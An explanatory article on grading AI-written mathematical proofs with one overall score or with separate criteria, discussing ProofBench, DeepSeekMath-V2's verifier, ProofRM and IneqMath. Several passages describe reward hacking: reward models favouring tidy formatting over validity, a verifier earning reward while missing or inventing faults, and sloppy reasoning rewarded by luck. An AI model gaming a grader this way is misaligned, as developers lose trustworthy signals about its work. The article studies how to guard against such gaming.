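# Single scores and separate criteria in judging AI-written mathematical proofs

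## What it means to grade a proof with one score or with several criteria

A mathematical proof establishes a statement through steps that a competent reader can check. Large language models now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose faster than mathematicians can read them, so researchers use other language models to grade them. The grades measure how well a model does mathematics. In training, they also supply the reward, which is the number the model is trained to increase. A grader can give the whole proof a single score, or it can judge several criteria separately, such as whether every case appears and whether each cited fact is true, and the answers are then combined by a formula. It is not obvious which method catches more of the errors that break a proof, or which is less influenced by tidy formatting.

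### Why proofs need graders

Much of the recent progress in machine mathematics came from problems with a final answer, such as an integer, that a program can compare with the correct one. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* that this method does not carry over to proofs, because many "prove that" problems have no final answer, and even a correct final answer may come from reasoning with serious errors.

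Formal checking goes further by testing every step of a proof against logical axioms. A mathematician or a model can write the proof in Lean, a programming language, and have a small program called the kernel do the checking. The kernel can check proofs that no person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker before declaring "full confidence" in the result.

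But the kernel checks only what somebody has written in Lean, and Ma and colleagues call automatic translation from prose brittle. A reader also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem claimed in the prose. For one release with Lean certificates, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve such statements to read in place of 249 pages. A Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that a different prose argument for the same conclusion is correct.

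Meanwhile, AI models are producing more proofs in prose. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted attempts at the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge, and it acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned solutions to the challenge that had at first looked credible. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. In the same article Andrew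 Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expresses concern about the part without Lean formalisations. He expects most of the papers to turn out correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that two others borrowed. The company revised another fourteen manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, but the later Infobae article credits outside experts.

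### A false proof of a true theorem

Suppose a grader must judge a model's attempt to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational, that is, not a ratio of two whole numbers. The model answers in neat numbered steps: √2 is irrational; √3 is irrational; the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational; therefore √2 + √3 is irrational. The conclusion and the first two steps are true, but the third step is false, since √2 and −√2 are both irrational and add up to 0. The argument depends on the third step, so it does not prove the conclusion.

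A correct proof is not much longer. Suppose $r=\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ were rational. Squaring gives $r^2=5+2\sqrt6$, so $\sqrt6=(r^2-5)/2$ would be rational. But if $\sqrt6=a/b$ in lowest terms, then $a^2=6b^2$, so $a$ is even. Writing $a=2c$ gives $2c^2=3b^2$, so $b$ is also even, which contradicts the assumption that $a/b$ is in lowest terms.

A *substantive error* is a false claim, invalid inference or missing argument that leaves the theorem unproved. The claim about sums is one, and so was the wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscript, though it may have been a single character. The outdated citation that OpenAI corrected in the same round of revisions was a presentation flaw. A *false positive* occurs when a grader accepts a flawed proof or scores it too high.

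A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade a text. A *reward model* also grades text, but developers train it for that purpose, and a second model then learns to raise its score during training. Either can give an *overall score* (also called a scalar score), which is one number or verdict for the whole proof with no separately recorded judgments behind it. With the √2 + √3 answer, an overall judge has to decide whether the whole text proves the theorem, which means finding the bad sentence unaided and deciding how much it matters when the rest is correct.

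The other practice is to judge a proof on *separate criteria*. The grader makes several judgments, each about one quality or one required step, and reports them separately or combines them. A *rubric* is the written statement of what to judge and how much each part counts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. It also lists holistic rubrics, which yield a single overall judgment, but treats them as a precursor to true rubrics.

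A list of general criteria for proofs might include completeness, factual accuracy, logical validity and clarity. A judge grading the √2 + √3 answer for accuracy would check each statement and should flag the one about sums as false. The judge would find nothing wrong with the answer's clarity. Completeness is harder to grade, because the answer has premises, a reason and a conclusion, but the reason is invalid.

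A *marking scheme* is a rubric for one problem that gives points for particular steps of a solution and lists point deductions. For √2 + √3, it might reward squaring the sum, deducing that √6 would be rational if the sum were, and proving that √6 is irrational. A judge using this scheme finds none of those steps in the flawed proof and can withhold the points without noticing that the claim about sums is false. This helps when the false claim sounds plausible.

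A drawback is that somebody has to write the scheme, usually from a *reference solution* (a correct proof that the grader can use for comparison), and a good proof may use a different method. For example, if $r$ is rational, squaring $r-\sqrt2=\sqrt3$ gives $\sqrt2=(r^2-1)/(2r)$, so $\sqrt2$ would be rational too. Given that $\sqrt2$ is irrational, this proof is complete, and it never mentions $\sqrt6$. Prompt writers try to allow for such cases. The prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, has the judge map the steps of a different but valid method onto equivalent checkpoints. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) presents the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script".

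### Four choices in building a grader

Graders differ in how fine their scale is, what the judge reads, how many judgments it returns and how many model calls it needs. Papers often change several of these at once and attribute the result to "rubrics", so it helps to distinguish them.

Each judgment is made on a scale, which can be pass or fail, or can run from 0 to 7, as in the major mathematics competitions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical and scientific answers rather than proofs, judges marked every criterion either as true or false or from 0 to 10. Five true-or-false criteria of equal weight give six possible totals, so a checklist produces a finer final score than one pass/fail verdict even if none of the individual judgments is any better.

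What the judge reads can also vary. Ma and colleagues tried four conditions on *ProofBench*, their collection of 435 model-written proofs with expert grades: only generic instructions, a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a "Full" setting, with a reference solution and marking scheme, to a "Blind" setting with neither. For research-level mathematics, the blind setting may be the only one available, so a prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) supplies only the problem and the proof.

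The word "rubric" is misleading about the number of judgments recorded. In all four of Ma and colleagues' conditions and both of Ospanov and colleagues' settings, the judge returns one integer from 0 to 7. A judge with a marking scheme may well work through the checkpoints one by one in its reasoning, but only the total is recorded, so nobody can reweight the parts, and a favourable impression of the whole can still determine the score. Studies of this kind can therefore show that giving judges a marking scheme brings them closer to experts, but they don't test whether several recorded judgments are better than one. To test that, researchers would have to give the same marking scheme to two judges, ask one for a total and the other for a verdict on each checkpoint, and add up the verdicts by a fixed rule.

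A judge can return verdicts on several criteria in one call to the model or in a separate call for each criterion, and the choice matters if the presence of other criteria shifts a verdict. Papers use different terms for these two methods. Zhang and colleagues use "batched" and "independent", while *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses "joint" and "isolation". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses "holistic" for a judge that reads the whole rubric at once and returns one verdict per criterion, so its "holistic" results are for batched criteria, not an overall score.

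| Grader | Scale | What the judge reads besides task and answer | Judgments returned | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* | 0–7 | Nothing | One | One |
| ProofGrader, the best judge of Ma and colleagues | 0–7 | Reference solution and marking scheme | One (an aggregate of five runs) | Five, all for the same judgment |
| Joint mode in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Yes/no or a short numerical scale | All the criteria | One per criterion | One |
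| Independent mode of Zhang and colleagues | True/false or 0–10 | One criterion at a time | One per criterion | One per criterion |

### How researchers measure a grader

Most studies compare the judge's grades with those of human experts. The plainest comparison is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the two in points:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i-y_i|$$

Here $y_i$ is the expert's grade for proof $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the judge's. Dropping the absolute value gives the *bias*, which is positive when the judge overgrades on average. *Correlation*, usually Pearson's $r$, measures how close the judge's grades come to rising in a straight line with the expert's. Its maximum is 1, and overgrading every proof by the same amount does not change it.

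*Quadratic weighted kappa* measures agreement beyond chance and punishes large misses hardest. The definition that Ospanov and colleagues use is equivalent to

$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{D}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $D$ is the sum, over all the proofs, of the squared difference between the two graders' grades. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the sum to expect if both graders kept their own mix of grades but handed them out independently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A miss by four points weighs sixteen times as much as a miss by one.

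These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose an expert gives four proofs scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5. A judge that scores each proof two points higher has a correlation of 1 with the expert, a mean absolute error of 2 and a kappa of about 0.64. A judge that gives every proof a 1 has a lower mean absolute error, 1.5, even though it doesn't distinguish good proofs from bad ones. Its kappa is 0 and its correlation is undefined. Most model-written proofs of hard competition problems score low, so a judge can look accurate on mean absolute error partly because it gives low scores.

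Experts do not agree perfectly either. Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with planted errors. The annotators gave the same grade 58 percent of the time and came within one point of each other 85 percent of the time. Their mean absolute error was 0.62 and their kappa was 0.76. In ProofBench, experts who graded the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time. Once a judge's error is about as small as the disagreement between experts, further improvement is hard to interpret.

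The *false-positive rate* is the share of flawed proofs that the grader accepts. Unlike the measures so far, it isolates the failure that matters most for a proof. Calculating it from scores on a scale from 0 to 7 requires choosing a pass mark first. Some papers, including Zhang and colleagues', report its complement, the true-negative rate. Accuracy can hide the problem completely. If 90 of 100 proofs are sound, a grader that accepts all 100 is right 90 percent of the time but has a false-positive rate of 100 percent.

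In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes $n$ proofs of one theorem, and a grader is judged by the grade experts give to the proof it scores highest. Researchers use the test as a stand-in for training, where the reward must also separate better attempts from worse ones. Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. For each problem, the proof the experts graded highest averaged 4.62 points out of 7. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14, and those of a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference between the two graders to the scale, since a pass/fail judge cannot rank the proofs it marks correct. The scale probably explains a good part of the difference, but ProofGrader also pools five runs and uses a reference solution and a marking scheme, so some of the gap may have other causes.

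## The case for one overall judgment

ProofGrader reads a reference solution and a marking scheme but still returns one number per proof, and there is a good case for giving only one. A proof either establishes its theorem or it doesn't, and that depends on the argument as a whole. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say a grader has to check that the proof uses correct and useful theorems, that the conditions of those theorems hold, and that the steps lead to the stated conclusion. They think this takes both careful checking of each step and an overall understanding of the logic.

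A proof can fail even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an answer might argue that $r=\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ is irrational as follows. If $r$ were rational, $r^2$ would be too, so it is enough to show that $r^2$ is irrational. But $r^2=5+2\sqrt6$, which is irrational because $\sqrt6$ is. And $\sqrt6$ is irrational because $\sqrt6=(r^2-5)/2$ and $r^2$ is irrational. Each claim follows from the one cited for it, but the last two depend on each other, so the answer doesn't prove that $r$ is irrational. A judge that checks each line only against its stated premise will pass all of them. A rubric could include a line about circular reasoning, but somebody would have to think of it in advance, and the judge would still have to read the whole proof to apply it.

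The sound parts of a broken proof don't prove part of the theorem. In the earlier answer, which claimed that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational, three of the four sentences are true. An overall judge can reject the proof because of the false one, while a grader that scores separate criteria can do so only if the formula for combining the scores allows it.

Valid proofs of one theorem can also differ in their pivotal steps, style and level of detail, as Yang and colleagues stress, so a marking scheme may not fit the proof being judged. An open problem has no known solution on which to base a scheme. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, and they set out to train a model to do the same.

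All of this assumes a judge strong enough to follow a whole argument. Overall scorers differ a lot in that respect.

### Reward models trained on preferences

The older kind of overall scorer learns from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a network to output a number $r$ for each answer, so that the numbers predict the picks. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

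$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\sigma(r(a)-r(b)),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ over the annotated pairs, where $a$ is the answer the annotator chose and $b$ is the other answer.

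The network's predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to one problem would not change them. The score can therefore rank two attempts at a theorem, but no particular value of $r$ indicates that a proof is valid.

The formula also puts no limit on which features of a text $r$ responds to. Suppose that $r=w_v v+w_f f$, where $v$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1 for a tidily formatted proof and 0 otherwise. A training step on one pair changes the formatting weight $w_f$ in proportion to

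$$\bigl(1-\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\bigr)\,\bigl(f(a)-f(b)\bigr)$$

The first factor is always positive, so $w_f$ grows when the chosen proof is tidier and shrinks when the rejected proof is tidier. If tidy proofs win more often than untidy ones, $w_f$ starts to grow, regardless of why they win.

Whether the formatting weight $w_f$ stays positive depends on how well the network detects validity. If the annotators cared only about validity and the network could measure it perfectly, the network would learn to ignore formatting. But validity is harder to detect than tidiness. In the extreme case, suppose the network can't detect validity at all, and annotators chose the tidy proof 80 percent of the time when exactly one proof in a pair was tidy. The best fit is then $\sigma(w_f)=0.8$, which gives $w_f=\ln4\approx1.39$. Even if the annotators ignored formatting and the tidy proofs were simply correct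 more often, the network will score a tidy false proof 1.39 points above an untidy correct one.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, attribute these weaknesses to a lack of reasoning, since a scalar reward model of this type outputs its score without any intermediate steps. In their view, this makes it mostly ineffective for teaching a model to reason and prone to reward hacking, where the model in training raises its reward without getting better at the task.

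### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on its verifier

A newer kind of overall scorer writes an analysis first and gives its verdict afterwards. The verifier that Shao and colleagues trained at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, works this way. It reads a problem, a proof and a general grading instruction, with no reference solution, and it reports the faults it finds. Then it gives one of three scores:

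- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

A proof that cites a result without proving it cannot get a score of 1. Shao and colleagues call the instruction a rubric, but the verifier gives each proof a single score.

For training data, they collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of mathematics contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. The verifier received a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for each proof, where $s$ was the experts' score and $s'$ was its own, provided its answer had the right format. A score one level off earned half the reward, and a score two levels off earned nothing.

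This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can miss the real fault in a flawed proof, invent another, and still get the full reward if its score is right. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the faults named in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. It then rates the analysis, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that rating.

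The table shows this for a proof that the experts scored 0.5, assuming the second model follows its prompt and finds no other problem with the analysis.

| Verifier's output | Reward for the score | Second model's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.5, naming only real faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0.5, naming one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0.5, naming only invented faults | 1 | 0 | 0 |
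| Score 1, naming no faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the second model's prompt, which requires it to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The check therefore catches invented faults but not missed ones, which are usually the worse failure in a grader of proofs. Missing faults lowers the verifier's reward only through the score. The verifier loses the whole reward if the proof is fatally flawed, but in the case above, a verifier that misses every fault gets the same reward as one that reports a real fault and an invented one, and a higher reward than one that reports only invented faults.

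After Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's analyses, the average quality of those analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also produced the quality ratings, so part of the gain may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

The verifier then supplied the reward for a generator, a model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that the generator tended to grade its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they had it write a self-assessment after each proof. In the reward, the proof's score has a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment's score 0.24. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless, but it earns nothing if the generator rates it as correct.

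Reading a proof repeatedly makes up for some of the verifier's mistakes. If each reading had an independent 10 percent chance of catching a certain fault, 64 readings would all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. More readings don't help if the model can't recognise the fault at all. Shao and colleagues used repeated reading to label new proofs automatically. The verifier read each proof many times, the second model checked the faults it named, and a proof with no confirmed fault got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

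For the hardest competition problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best until one passed every check or 16 rounds were up. Human experts then graded the top-scoring proofs. They accepted solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave the system 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. This is good evidence that a three-level verdict without a marking scheme can steer a model towards proofs that experts accept. But Shao and colleagues did not train a version on separate criteria for comparison, so these results don't show whether criteria would have done better or worse.

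### Proof-RM and labels without experts

Shao and colleagues needed experts for their first labels, but Yang and colleagues wanted to train a whole-proof reward model with as little human grading as possible. Their model, ProofRM, takes a problem and a proof, reasons about them and outputs "true" or "false".

Yang and colleagues first considered a popular way to avoid grading proofs, which is to turn a proof problem into a question with a checkable answer. Instead of proving an inequality, for example, a model might have to find the best bound. They found that an undergraduate with modest competition experience could often guess such answers without a proof. The student got 84 percent right on one dataset of inequalities with a one-minute limit, and 70 percent on another dataset that asks whether to prove or disprove a statement, where random guessing should get about half right. A model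 trained on these questions could also learn to guess, so the researchers decided to judge proofs directly.

That required many flawed proofs, which are scarce. Yang and colleagues had four language models produce variations from official solutions and real student scripts. Sometimes a model rephrased an existing proof or wrote its own from scratch. Sometimes it filled in key steps that the researchers had hidden, which often produced subtle errors similar to those people make.

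Three models then checked each proof, five times in all, and the researchers kept a label only if all five checks agreed. Human graders checked a sample from each combination of source, method and generating model. The researchers discarded the whole combination if the graders agreed with the models too rarely, and the last round of sampling required 90 percent agreement. This left 28 combinations and 20,904 labelled proofs. The researchers estimate that the procedure saved more than 90 percent of the time needed to check the proofs one by one. However, the training set excludes proofs on which the checks disagreed, and these probably include many of the subtle cases. If all three models miss an error, the proof enters the set with the label "true" unless a human happens to sample it.

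In training, ProofRM earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. After long training, its output became repetitive and incoherent. Yang and colleagues suspect the two-way verdict was the cause, because with only two possible answers, sloppy reasoning often reaches the right one by luck and gets rewarded. DeepSeek's first verifier had much the same loophole, but Yang and colleagues fixed it differently. They had another model check ProofRM's output for repeated phrases, hasty conclusions and irrelevant text, and told it not to assess the mathematics. This check, together with a change to how training weights long and short outputs, kept training stable. The check doesn't test whether ProofRM rejects a proof for the right reason.

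On a test set that human experts graded twice, the largest version of ProofRM reached 82.4 percent accuracy, up from 72.5 percent for the model it started from. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both helped label the training data, scored about 74.5 percent. But the test set resembles the training data in its mix of sources and styles, and ProofRM did not lead on the Open Proof Corpus, a separate collection of human-graded proofs. Its accuracy there rose from 70.2 to 81.3 percent, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Flash at 82.7 and OpenAI's o3 at 83.1. These accuracy figures also give equal weight to accepting a flawed proof and rejecting a correct one.

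Yang and colleagues ranked proofs with a true-or-false judge by running ProofRM eight times on each proof and averaging the verdicts, which gives nine possible scores. In best-of-n selection on 18 recent competition problems, with 48 proofs for each, the smallest version matched or beat some leading closed models. The average measures how consistently the model accepts a proof, which is slightly different from partial credit, because a proof that passes half the time isn't necessarily half right.

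### Does a reasoning judge need a list?

Aggarwal and colleagues go further for reasoning judges, describing rubric-based grading as a special case of their own method because the judge "implicitly internalizes and flexibly applies such rubrics through its reasoning". This is true in the weak sense that a judge that follows written instructions can also follow a written rubric. The more interesting claim is that a judge does as well without the rubric as with it.

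Their evidence comes from training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 3,000 mathematics problems. They varied the grader that supplied the reward, gave it no reference answers, and tested the trained model on five sets of competition problems.

| Source of the reward | Size of grader (billions of parameters) | Average score on the five sets (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | – | 35.20 |
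| AceMath-7B-RM, the best of three scalar reward models | 7 | 36.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reasoning judge | 8 | 35.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a reasoning judge | 1.7 | 38.84 |
| Qwen3-32B as a reasoning judge | 32 | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B with further training as a judge | 32 | 43.41 |

The best judge was much larger than any of the three scalar reward models, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-1.7B also beat all three when acting as its own judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not, so reasoning before the verdict seems to help only when the judge reasons well enough.

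This evidence about rubrics is weaker than it looks, because Aggarwal and colleagues compared their judges with scalar reward models and with programs or models that check final answers, but not with a judge that had an explicit rubric. The competition problems also have final answers, so the scores don't measure whether the trained model writes valid proofs. The experiment gives fair support for using reasoning judges over scalar reward models, but it didn't test whether a rubric would improve the reasoning judge.

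*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test, in mathematics and coding. Models trained with a language-model judge did better when the judge's prompt included a rubric of typical errors, and best when training also penalised overly short reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that judges have already learned the rubric, at least for the judges tested, though a stronger judge might need the list less. But a judge can use a list of errors and still give one verdict, so the result does not favour recording the criteria separately.

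### What one number hides

The main objection to an overall score is that it doesn't show the reasons behind the judgment. DeepSeek's verifier may give a proof 0.5 for either an arithmetic slip or a skipped argument. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes weighted criterion scores as interpretable and controllable by comparison, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) claims that a total built from such scores is more informative than a flat holistic score.

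A single score can come with a written critique that points to the faulty line or names a fault that no criterion covers. When separate criteria are added up, the reasons are also lost in the total, because different patterns of verdicts can produce the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. With five yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, there are ten ways to score three out of five. Anyone who wants the reasons has to keep the critique with a single score, or the individual verdicts with a total. The verdicts are much easier to tabulate over thousands of proofs, because somebody has to read the critiques.

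A critique is also useful only if it is true. DeepSeek's verifier scored proofs equally accurately whether its analyses were rated 0.85 or 0.96 for quality, so an accurate score is little evidence of a good analysis. Separate criteria have a similar problem, since a judge can mark a criterion as failed for a bad reason.

In training, the critique often goes unused. Aggarwal and colleagues' judges write out their reasoning, but only the score updates the model being trained. Shao and colleagues made more use of the critiques when they ran their system on competition problems. They paired each leading proof with eight of the verifier's analyses, favouring those that reported faults, and had the generator write a new version of the proof in response to each.

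## The case for separately judged criteria

Supporters of separate criteria would replace the overall judge's one large question with several small ones. A model can check whether two irrational numbers always have an irrational sum more easily than it can assess a page-long argument containing that claim. Chen and colleagues include this idea in their definition of a rubric, which requires criteria to be explicit, mutually independent and individually verifiable.

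Supporters also want to know where a mark came from. Suppose a judge gives the neat but false proof about √2 + √3 a 0 for factual accuracy, logical rigour and completeness, and a 1 for clarity. With equal weights, the proof scores 0.25 overall, and the separate marks show that all of it came from clarity. The developers can then reduce the weight of clarity, or give no marks to a proof with a false claim. The separate marks help in this way only if the tidy layout doesn't also raise the mark for accuracy.

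Explicit weights can also be checked, unlike the weights hidden inside an overall score. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, more of the score went to criteria that a panel considered less essential. The panel was five expert personas played by a language model, so human experts might disagree with it.

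The idea of judging criteria separately comes from education, where rubrics that do this are called analytic and those that give a single mark are called holistic. Aich and colleagues, drawing on the education researcher Susan Brookhart, describe holistic rubrics as faster but less informative, and analytic rubrics as better for giving students feedback.

### Three ways to divide the judgment

A grader can give separate judgments for general qualities, for steps of a marking scheme or for types of error. These sample questions show how each approach might look for a proof about √2 + √3.

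| Division | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| General qualities | Factual accuracy: "Are all cited facts and calculations correct?" |
| | Logical rigour: "Does each step follow from earlier ones?" |
| | Completeness: "Is there an argument for everything the theorem claims?" |
| | Clarity: "Can a reader tell what each step is for?" |
| Steps of a marking scheme | "2 points for showing that √6 would be rational if √2 + √3 were" |
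| | "4 points for proving that √6 is irrational" |
| | "1 point for drawing the conclusion" |
| Types of error | "Does the proof draw a general conclusion from particular examples?" |
| | "Does it assume what it sets out to prove?" |

General qualities apply to any proof, even of an open problem, but they don't help the judge find the faults. A marking scheme lists what to look for, but only in one problem. A list of error types applies to a whole class of problems and describes what the faults look like, but the judge may miss a fault that isn't listed.

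Error lists therefore often include a catch-all category. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had human evaluators label mistakes in model-written proofs with six types from earlier work: proof by example, proposals without verification, invented facts, circular reasoning, trial and error, and miscalculation. The paper added a seventh type, "wrong logical conclusion", for mathematical errors that fitted none of the six.

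### What accuracy and completeness mean for a proof

A proof is *factually accurate* if everything stated in it as fact is true. The theorems cited must exist and be stated correctly, their conditions must hold wherever they are used, and the calculations must be right. Assumptions made for the sake of argument don't count, so "suppose √2 + √3 is rational" is not an inaccuracy.

A judge can't use accuracy to assess what a proof derives from a false assumption, because in logic a false assumption implies everything. For example, "if √2 + √3 is rational, then 1 = 2" is true because √2 + √3 is irrational, but a proof that jumped from the first claim to the second would be worthless. The judge can assess those steps for logical rigour instead, by checking whether each conclusion follows for the reason given.

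A proof is *complete* if it contains a sufficient argument for everything the theorem claims. It has to cover every case and both directions of an "if and only if", and justify each step that its readers can't take for granted. Checking only that the expected parts are present isn't enough, because a text can contain all of them and prove nothing.

Consider this attempt to prove by induction that $n^2+n$ is even for every positive whole number $n$:

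- Base case: for $n=1$, $n^2+n=2$, which is even.
- Inductive hypothesis: assume that $n^2+n$ is even for some $n$.
- Inductive step: by the hypothesis, $(n+1)^2+(n+1)$ is also even.
- Conclusion: by induction, $n^2+n$ is always even.

The proof has every part of an induction, and every claim it makes about evenness is true. But the third line applies a hypothesis about $n$ to $n+1$ without giving a reason. The same wording would "prove" that $n^2+n+41$ is always prime. The base case gives 43, which is prime, and the rest is argued as before, yet $n=40$ gives $1681=41^2$.

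The repair takes one line: $(n+1)^2+(n+1)=(n^2+n)+2(n+1)$, which is a sum of two even numbers. A judge who asks whether there is an inductive step will pass both versions, but a judge who asks whether the proof derives the case $n+1$ from the case $n$ will pass only the repaired one.

### One judge for each kind of error

The best-developed example of judging by error type is IneqMath, a benchmark of Olympiad-level inequalities that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, or people of that level, wrote its 200 test problems. The answer to each problem is either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so a program can check it. Models must also show their reasoning.

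One judge checks the answer, and four others each look for one kind of flaw in the reasoning. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on a development set of about 80 solutions. The table gives accuracy and F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Judge | What it looks for | Accuracy | F1 |
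|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case | A general conclusion drawn from special values or extreme cases | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Logical gap | Skipped steps and unsupported claims | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Numerical approximation | Rounded decimals used in place of exact values | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Numerical computation | Wrong arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Sheng and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.93, but that average includes the answer judge, which scored a perfect 1. The four reasoning judges average about 0.91.

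Unlike the other judges, the arithmetic judge uses code. A model picks out the numerical equations in a solution and writes Python to check them, with a small tolerance for rounding. It can catch errors only in the equations it picks out. In one failure, it extracted only one of a solution's several equations and missed the incorrect one.

As a baseline, Sheng and colleagues asked one general-purpose model to assess the answer and all four kinds of flaw together, and its judgments agreed poorly with the human labels. This is evidence for splitting the task, but the specialised judges had other advantages. Each had a detailed prompt with worked examples, and the researchers chose the model behind each judge partly by its performance on the same development set. For logical gaps, accuracy ranged from 64.6 percent with GPT-4o mini to 96.3 percent with o4-mini, so narrowing the question is not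 enough to make a weak judge reliable.

Scores fell steeply once the judges checked the reasoning as well as the answer.

| Model | Correct answer (percent) | Correct answer and reasoning (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 |
| Average of the models in the main results | 43.0 | 5.0 |

On average, 85.0 percent of solutions failed the check for logical gaps and 59.7 percent failed the check for special cases. Only 6.8 percent failed the arithmetic check, though the arithmetic judge was the least reliable.

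Newer models have narrowed the gap. On IneqMath's public leaderboard, GPT-5, released in August 2025, answers 66.5 percent of problems correctly, and 47.0 percent both correctly and with sound reasoning. Part of the improvement comes from longer outputs. Sheng and colleagues limited most models to 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in their main tests, while the leaderboard entry for GPT-5 allowed 30,000.

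A correct answer is weak evidence of a valid proof, as the solutions show. One problem asks for the largest value of $abc+bcd+cde+dea+eab$ when five positive numbers add up to 5. OpenAI's o4-mini claimed that, by symmetry, the largest value must occur when all five are equal, which gives 5. That answer is right, but symmetry doesn't guarantee that the largest value occurs when the variables are equal. For example, $x^2+y^2$ is symmetric, but among non-negative numbers with $x+y=2$ it is smallest when they are equal and largest when one of them is 0.

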